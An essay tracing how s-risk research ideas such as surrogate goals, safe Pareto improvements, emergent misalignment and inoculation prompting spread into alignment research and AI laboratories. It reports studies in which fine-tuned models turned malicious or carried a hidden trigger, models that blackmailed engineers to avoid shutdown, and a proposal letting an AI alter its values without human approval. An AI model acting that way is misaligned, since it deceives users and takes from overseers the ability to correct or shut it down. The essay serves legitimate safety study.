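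The paper returns to the aim of spreading better values, which was part of Gloor's programme but fell outside Baumann's definition. It treats the problem as mainly one of values, so a label that leaves values out is of little use. Its main readers are policymakers and AI developers rather than the alignment researchers whom EAF had tried to reassure.

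## Which worst-case ideas alignment research and the laboratories have taken up

Ideas can spread further than money or staff. An alignment researcher with no interest in s-risks might use a method from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), perhaps for a different purpose, or might develop the same method independently. Independent development would show that the idea was useful, but not that CLR had influenced anyone. Both have happened, in research on threats between AI systems and in experiments on language models that turn malicious.

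### How a surrogate goal works

Surrogate goals, the extra goals that draw threats away from what matters, are about as old as worst-case AI safety. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Baumann coined the name in a December 2017 blog post, shortly before the date that Timelines gives.

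In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with the example of Bob, a small business owner who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare for this by telling his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her running the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and has the same effect on the agent, but it does not harm Bob if she carries it out.

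To see who gains, suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and that the advertisements would do $300 of damage. Suppose also that the agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats, and that Alice always carries out her threat if the agent refuses.

| Result | Alice | Bob, if she threatens advertisements | Bob, if she threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | +$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
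| The agent refuses | −$100 | −$300 | $0 |
| Average | +$80 | −$240 | −$120 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, and Bob's average loss falls by half. If the agent gave in more or less often than 60 per cent of the time, Alice's average would still be the same for both threats, and Bob would still save $300 each time the agent refused. In an s-risk, one AI might torture people or digital minds to put pressure on another. A surrogate goal would spare these victims even if the two AIs never learned to cooperate.

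Alice has no reason yet to choose the harmless threat, which is to burn money, over the threat about advertisements, since both earn her $80. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly tougher about advertisements. If the agent gave in to the advertisement threat only 59 per cent of the time, Alice would average $77 from it and would do better to threaten to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues left this refinement out of their experiments, partly because an incompetent opponent might overlook the surrogate goal and then face an agent tougher than Bob had wanted.

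The method also works only if Alice believes that the agent really minds threats to burn money, either because she can check what it cares about or because she has some other reason to trust it. Bob would lose nothing if his agent secretly ignored these threats, but if Alice suspected this, she would go back to advertisements.

Bob's simpler options have drawbacks. An agent that never gives in to threats leaves Alice worse off, so she has reason to resist the policy. Paying her to leave Bob alone requires estimating what she would otherwise have done. A surrogate goal does not leave Alice worse off, and Bob does not need to know how strong her position is.

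### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into what they call safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does this however the parties would have behaved without it, so they do not have to agree on a prediction of that behaviour.

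*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose whether to dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare. Before playing, they sign a binding agreement. Each then writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the agreement specifies what they must do for each pair of answers. In the table, the first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

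| What they write | Ordinary game | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* in the ordinary game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so no payoff falls and most rise. This keeps each player's outcomes in the same order and the gaps between them in the same proportion, so a player who would have dared in the ordinary game has the same reasons to write "dare" now.

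If both players write "dare", their new payoffs come from a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the real disaster and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. The average is (5 × −9 + 7 × 3) ÷ 12 = −2. The other improvements use a third move, conceding, which the second player would never choose alone because it gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. But 8 is more than the total of 6 they would share in any of the other outcomes, so under the agreement the second player concedes and the first pays compensation. For example, if the first player wrote "dare" and the second wrote "swerve", the first pays 3 and keeps 5.

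An agreement to toss a coin for who gets to dare would be simpler. However, a player who thinks the other will swerve expects a payoff of 5 and would average only 3 from the coin toss. If both players expect to win, neither will agree to the toss, but both can sign the safe version without settling who was right.

AI systems might use the same principle to avoid a war. In one proposal from CLR, they bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but agree that if the talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The stronger side would still win, so it gives up nothing by agreeing, and neither side suffers the destruction of a real war.

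### Who has developed the idea

Game theorists can study safe Pareto improvements without any interest in s-risks. Sauerberg and Oesterheld present them as a way around the general problem that people who could gain from an agreement often disagree about what would happen without it. They examine what becomes possible if players can also destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result. In randomly generated games, these options made safe Pareto improvements available substantially more often than earlier methods, and payments between players helped most.

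*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who submit computer programs that can respond to each other's code. If the programs would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome, they "renegotiate" and move to one that is better for both players. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to cases where nobody knows how the players would settle on an outcome.

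These papers have appeared in academic venues, but they come from a small group of researchers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld list four earlier studies of safe Pareto improvements, and each has Oesterheld or CLR researchers among its authors. Conitzer and Sauerberg joined from universities, and the Future of Life Institute, which has no special focus on suffering, supported Oesterheld through a fellowship. The idea has gained collaborators and outside money, but there is less sign of a separate group developing it.

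Some well-known alignment researchers have at least considered surrogate goals. Christiano discussed them on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and Baumann's 2017 post was a runner-up for the AI alignment prize, according to an older page from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR says Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar proposal as part of his work on keeping AI designs far from the worst outcomes. Although he did not get the idea from the founders' circle, his proposal is evidence that someone outside it thought the problem worth solving.

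### Tests on language models

The theory of surrogate goals assumes that an AI can treat two very different threats as equally bad. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, in what they believe were the first such experiments. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then corrected the drafts by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the first.

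The models needed some preparation. Even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Any model that behaves this way will appear to have a surrogate goal, because it responds to every threat alike. The researchers therefore told the models not to give in to pointless threats, and then compared several ways of adding the surrogate goal:

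- **A prompt.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further on examples in which it answered surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones.
- **Three separate steps.** The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the message as an ordinary threat. It then answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals. In a variant, the researchers also trained a model specifically for the rewriting.

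Fine-tuning and the three-step method both came close to the desired behaviour, but the prompt did much worse. The fresh conversation matters because a model whose context shows that the threat is a surrogate may infer that its user has nothing to lose and refuse more often. An opponent who noticed this would return to the original threat.

A surrogate goal should also have no effect when nobody is making threats. Bob, for example, does not want his agent to campaign against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios without threats in which a model could stop money from burning. They roughly estimated that the three-step method changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, perform considerably worse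 on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often.

These results show that a surrogate goal is technically possible in a language model, at least in simple cases. The models were from about 2024 and could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent might call the police or answer hostile advertisements with its own. The experiments also had no opponent choosing which threat to make, so they did not test whether an opponent would believe the agent.

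OpenAI gave the project credits for using its models, Anthropic gave free access to its own, and CLR paid the remaining computing costs. Outsiders had designed the research, so the laboratories' support is not evidence that either company planned to use surrogate goals.

### CLR's case to AI companies

In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it had begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies and planned to turn the drafts into practical requests in 2026. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes tests that would show when current models recommend commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. He also plans to ask the technical staff who decide how companies train and deploy their models to take small steps, such as including good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in training data.

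DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without CLR's help, since the agreements benefit everyone. But he thinks the exceptions could be catastrophic. For example, two AIs might each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either could see what the other had done.

Agents might also refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it could raise the other side's demands. People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and an agent that no longer fears real damage might similarly bargain harder. Alice would then do worse than in the table above, where the agent gives in as often as before. DiGiovanni expects others to agree only if they are confident that taking part won't raise anyone's demands. Researchers have not settled what this requires or how an AI could prove it.

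Abstract problems like these may put off people who don't object to the aim. One commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda had prioritized other research after finding no good enough way to make progress on this subject. The commenter suggested adding concrete scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements would help. This is a single case, but it fits the view that researchers decline the work on its merits.

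### The emergent misalignment study

Alignment researchers have shown much more interest in experiments that CLR helped carry out on language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. A later paper on the same work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists both papers among its outputs, but it was one of several contributors. The 2025 paper has eight authors. One of them, Niels Warncke, leads CLR's research with language models. Another, Daniel Tan, joined CLR's staff only after taking part in its 2025 summer programme, by which time the study was already public. Owain Evans, the last author listed, runs a separate research group, Truthful AI.

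The researchers trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the retrained one did so more than 80 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans, compared with 0 per cent for the original. Across the models and questions the researchers tried, the rate was as high as 50 per cent.

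Two further experiments help explain the result. When the requests were for insecure code to use in a class on computer security, the model wrote the same kind of code but did not become malicious. The effect seems to have depended on the intention behind the code as well as the code itself. In the other experiment, the training data contained insecure code only after a particular trigger. The model then became malicious only when the trigger was present, so a developer who didn't know the trigger could have tested the model and found nothing wrong.

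### What other researchers did with the result

OpenAI researchers reproduced emergent misalignment within months of the first report. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

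They then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns. One pattern corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models removed most of the bad behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

Wang and colleagues found limits to the effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Human-written data produced broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect as broad but uneven. One expert told the Science Media Centre Spain that the average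 user should not worry too much about the *Nature* paper, but institutions using these models should.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn investigated where the malicious characters come from. They identified patterns that control misalignment in four openly available models and compared these patterns with a million web documents. The closest matches included stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

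This research counts against the argument that s-risks are unlikely because very few random goals would lead to them. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of cruel characters, and a small mistake in training can evidently make a model behave like one of them. Malice may therefore be closer to the intended design than the argument assumes. The experiments do not show how likely malice is in a much more capable AI. The retrained models were inconsistent, and a model that talks about enslaving people may have no stable goal of doing so.

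### Inoculation prompting

CLR also led work on a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on flawed examples while asking for the flaw. In a simple test, every example answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but kept the capitals. The instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training did not need to make Spanish a general habit. The same method reduced emergent misalignment.

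A second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), found the technique independently. The group, which included participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and two Anthropic researchers, trained models on code that cheated its tests while instructing them to cheat. The models became less likely to cheat later and kept most of the ability the researchers wanted to teach. According to a note in *Inoculation prompting*, the two groups learned of each other too late to merge their projects, but they coordinated publication and used the name Tan's group had proposed.

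Anthropic's interest thus comes partly from independent discovery. CLR says later work at Anthropic confirmed that the method can prevent cheating and the wider misalignment it causes. The UK government's AI Security Institute also lists the paper by Tan and colleagues among its research.

Maxime Riché and Warncke of CLR warned in February 2026 that this remedy can look more effective than it is, because a model may learn to show a trait only in conversations resembling its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which cites their warning, reports that common remedies can hide misalignment so that it appears only in particular contexts. CLR researchers have since worked on variants that leave fewer of these hidden triggers. Other safety researchers can use, test and criticise all this work without taking a position on s-risks.

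### What the s-risk agenda contributed

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies malicious AI characters because it worries most about AI that creates suffering deliberately, according to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*. If AIs end up misaligned, CLR would rather they were indifferent to people than spiteful or sadistic. A researcher who cares only about preventing extinction has less reason to distinguish between the two, since either kind of AI could kill everyone.

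Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took up the finding and added methods of their own, but for a different reason. Their stated purpose was ordinary alignment. They wanted to understand how models extend what they learn in training to new situations, which is a problem for any company that sells models.

It is also doubtful that the s-risk agenda led to the original discovery of emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that its focus on malicious personas motivated its work on emergent misalignment. But in its *2025 Plans*, personas were still only one of several contenders for its main research with language models, and it published the full agenda in 2026. Betley and colleagues called their result surprising, so they had probably not set out to find malicious personas. CLR's concern with suffering better explains why it kept working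 on the subject after the discovery.

The plans also show that CLR wanted an "externally legible" research programme, one that outsiders could easily appreciate, to build its reputation and lead to work with the leading laboratories. By that standard the choice succeeded. A sceptic could reply that CLR won attention by moving towards what alignment researchers already valued. Some of its staff's recent work supports this. In 2026 Warncke co-wrote a study of how models' own preferences influence their advice. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, rated the risk of an AI market crash lower when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. This could matter to anyone who relies on a model's advice, but its connection to astronomical suffering is indirect.

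CLR argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risks and s-risks. If so, its researchers did not have to choose between their own aim and everyone else's. This practical version of the shared-values argument has worked better for language models than for surrogate goals. That may be because malicious chatbots already cause trouble for the companies that make them, while AIs that blackmail each other are still mostly hypothetical.

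### Moral status and blackmail at Anthropic

Some concerns of the s-risk field also appear in what laboratories publish about their own models. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new "constitution", which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". The constitution also includes an apology from Anthropic for any unnecessary harm it is causing Claude, if Claude is the kind of being that can be harmed.

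Sotala and Gloor were worried about suffering subroutines that would appear after people had lost control of an AI, whereas Anthropic is considering what it may owe a model that it trains and sells. Treating Claude better would not prevent suffering subroutines, although a company that already takes the possibility of AI suffering seriously may be more willing to listen to Sotala and Gloor's argument. People can wonder whether a machine is conscious without having heard of s-risks, so the resemblance between the two concerns does not by itself show that Anthropic got the idea from worst-case AI safety.

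Anthropic has also studied threats. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Steen, Le and colleagues later wrote that, after its Claude 4 models showed this problem, the company saw that it had to improve its safety training. Jan Leike, whom Gloor had thanked for feedback in 2016, co-wrote that report. Baumann's 2018 definition of worst-case AI safety included keeping AI from making threats. But Anthropic was studying threats against people by an AI trying to stay in operation, which is a standard worry about losing control, while surrogate goals address threats against the AI.

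An ordinary safety rule could stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, counts seven absolute prohibitions in Anthropic's constitution, including one against undermining human oversight of AI. Anthropic says the constitution applies to its mainline, general-access models, but not fully to some specialised ones. DiGiovanni considers a similar, hypothetical rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, and later threats might target something that can suffer. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot possibly consult a human. A laboratory would have to decide whether protection in such a remote case justifies an exception to a rule it wants its models never to break.
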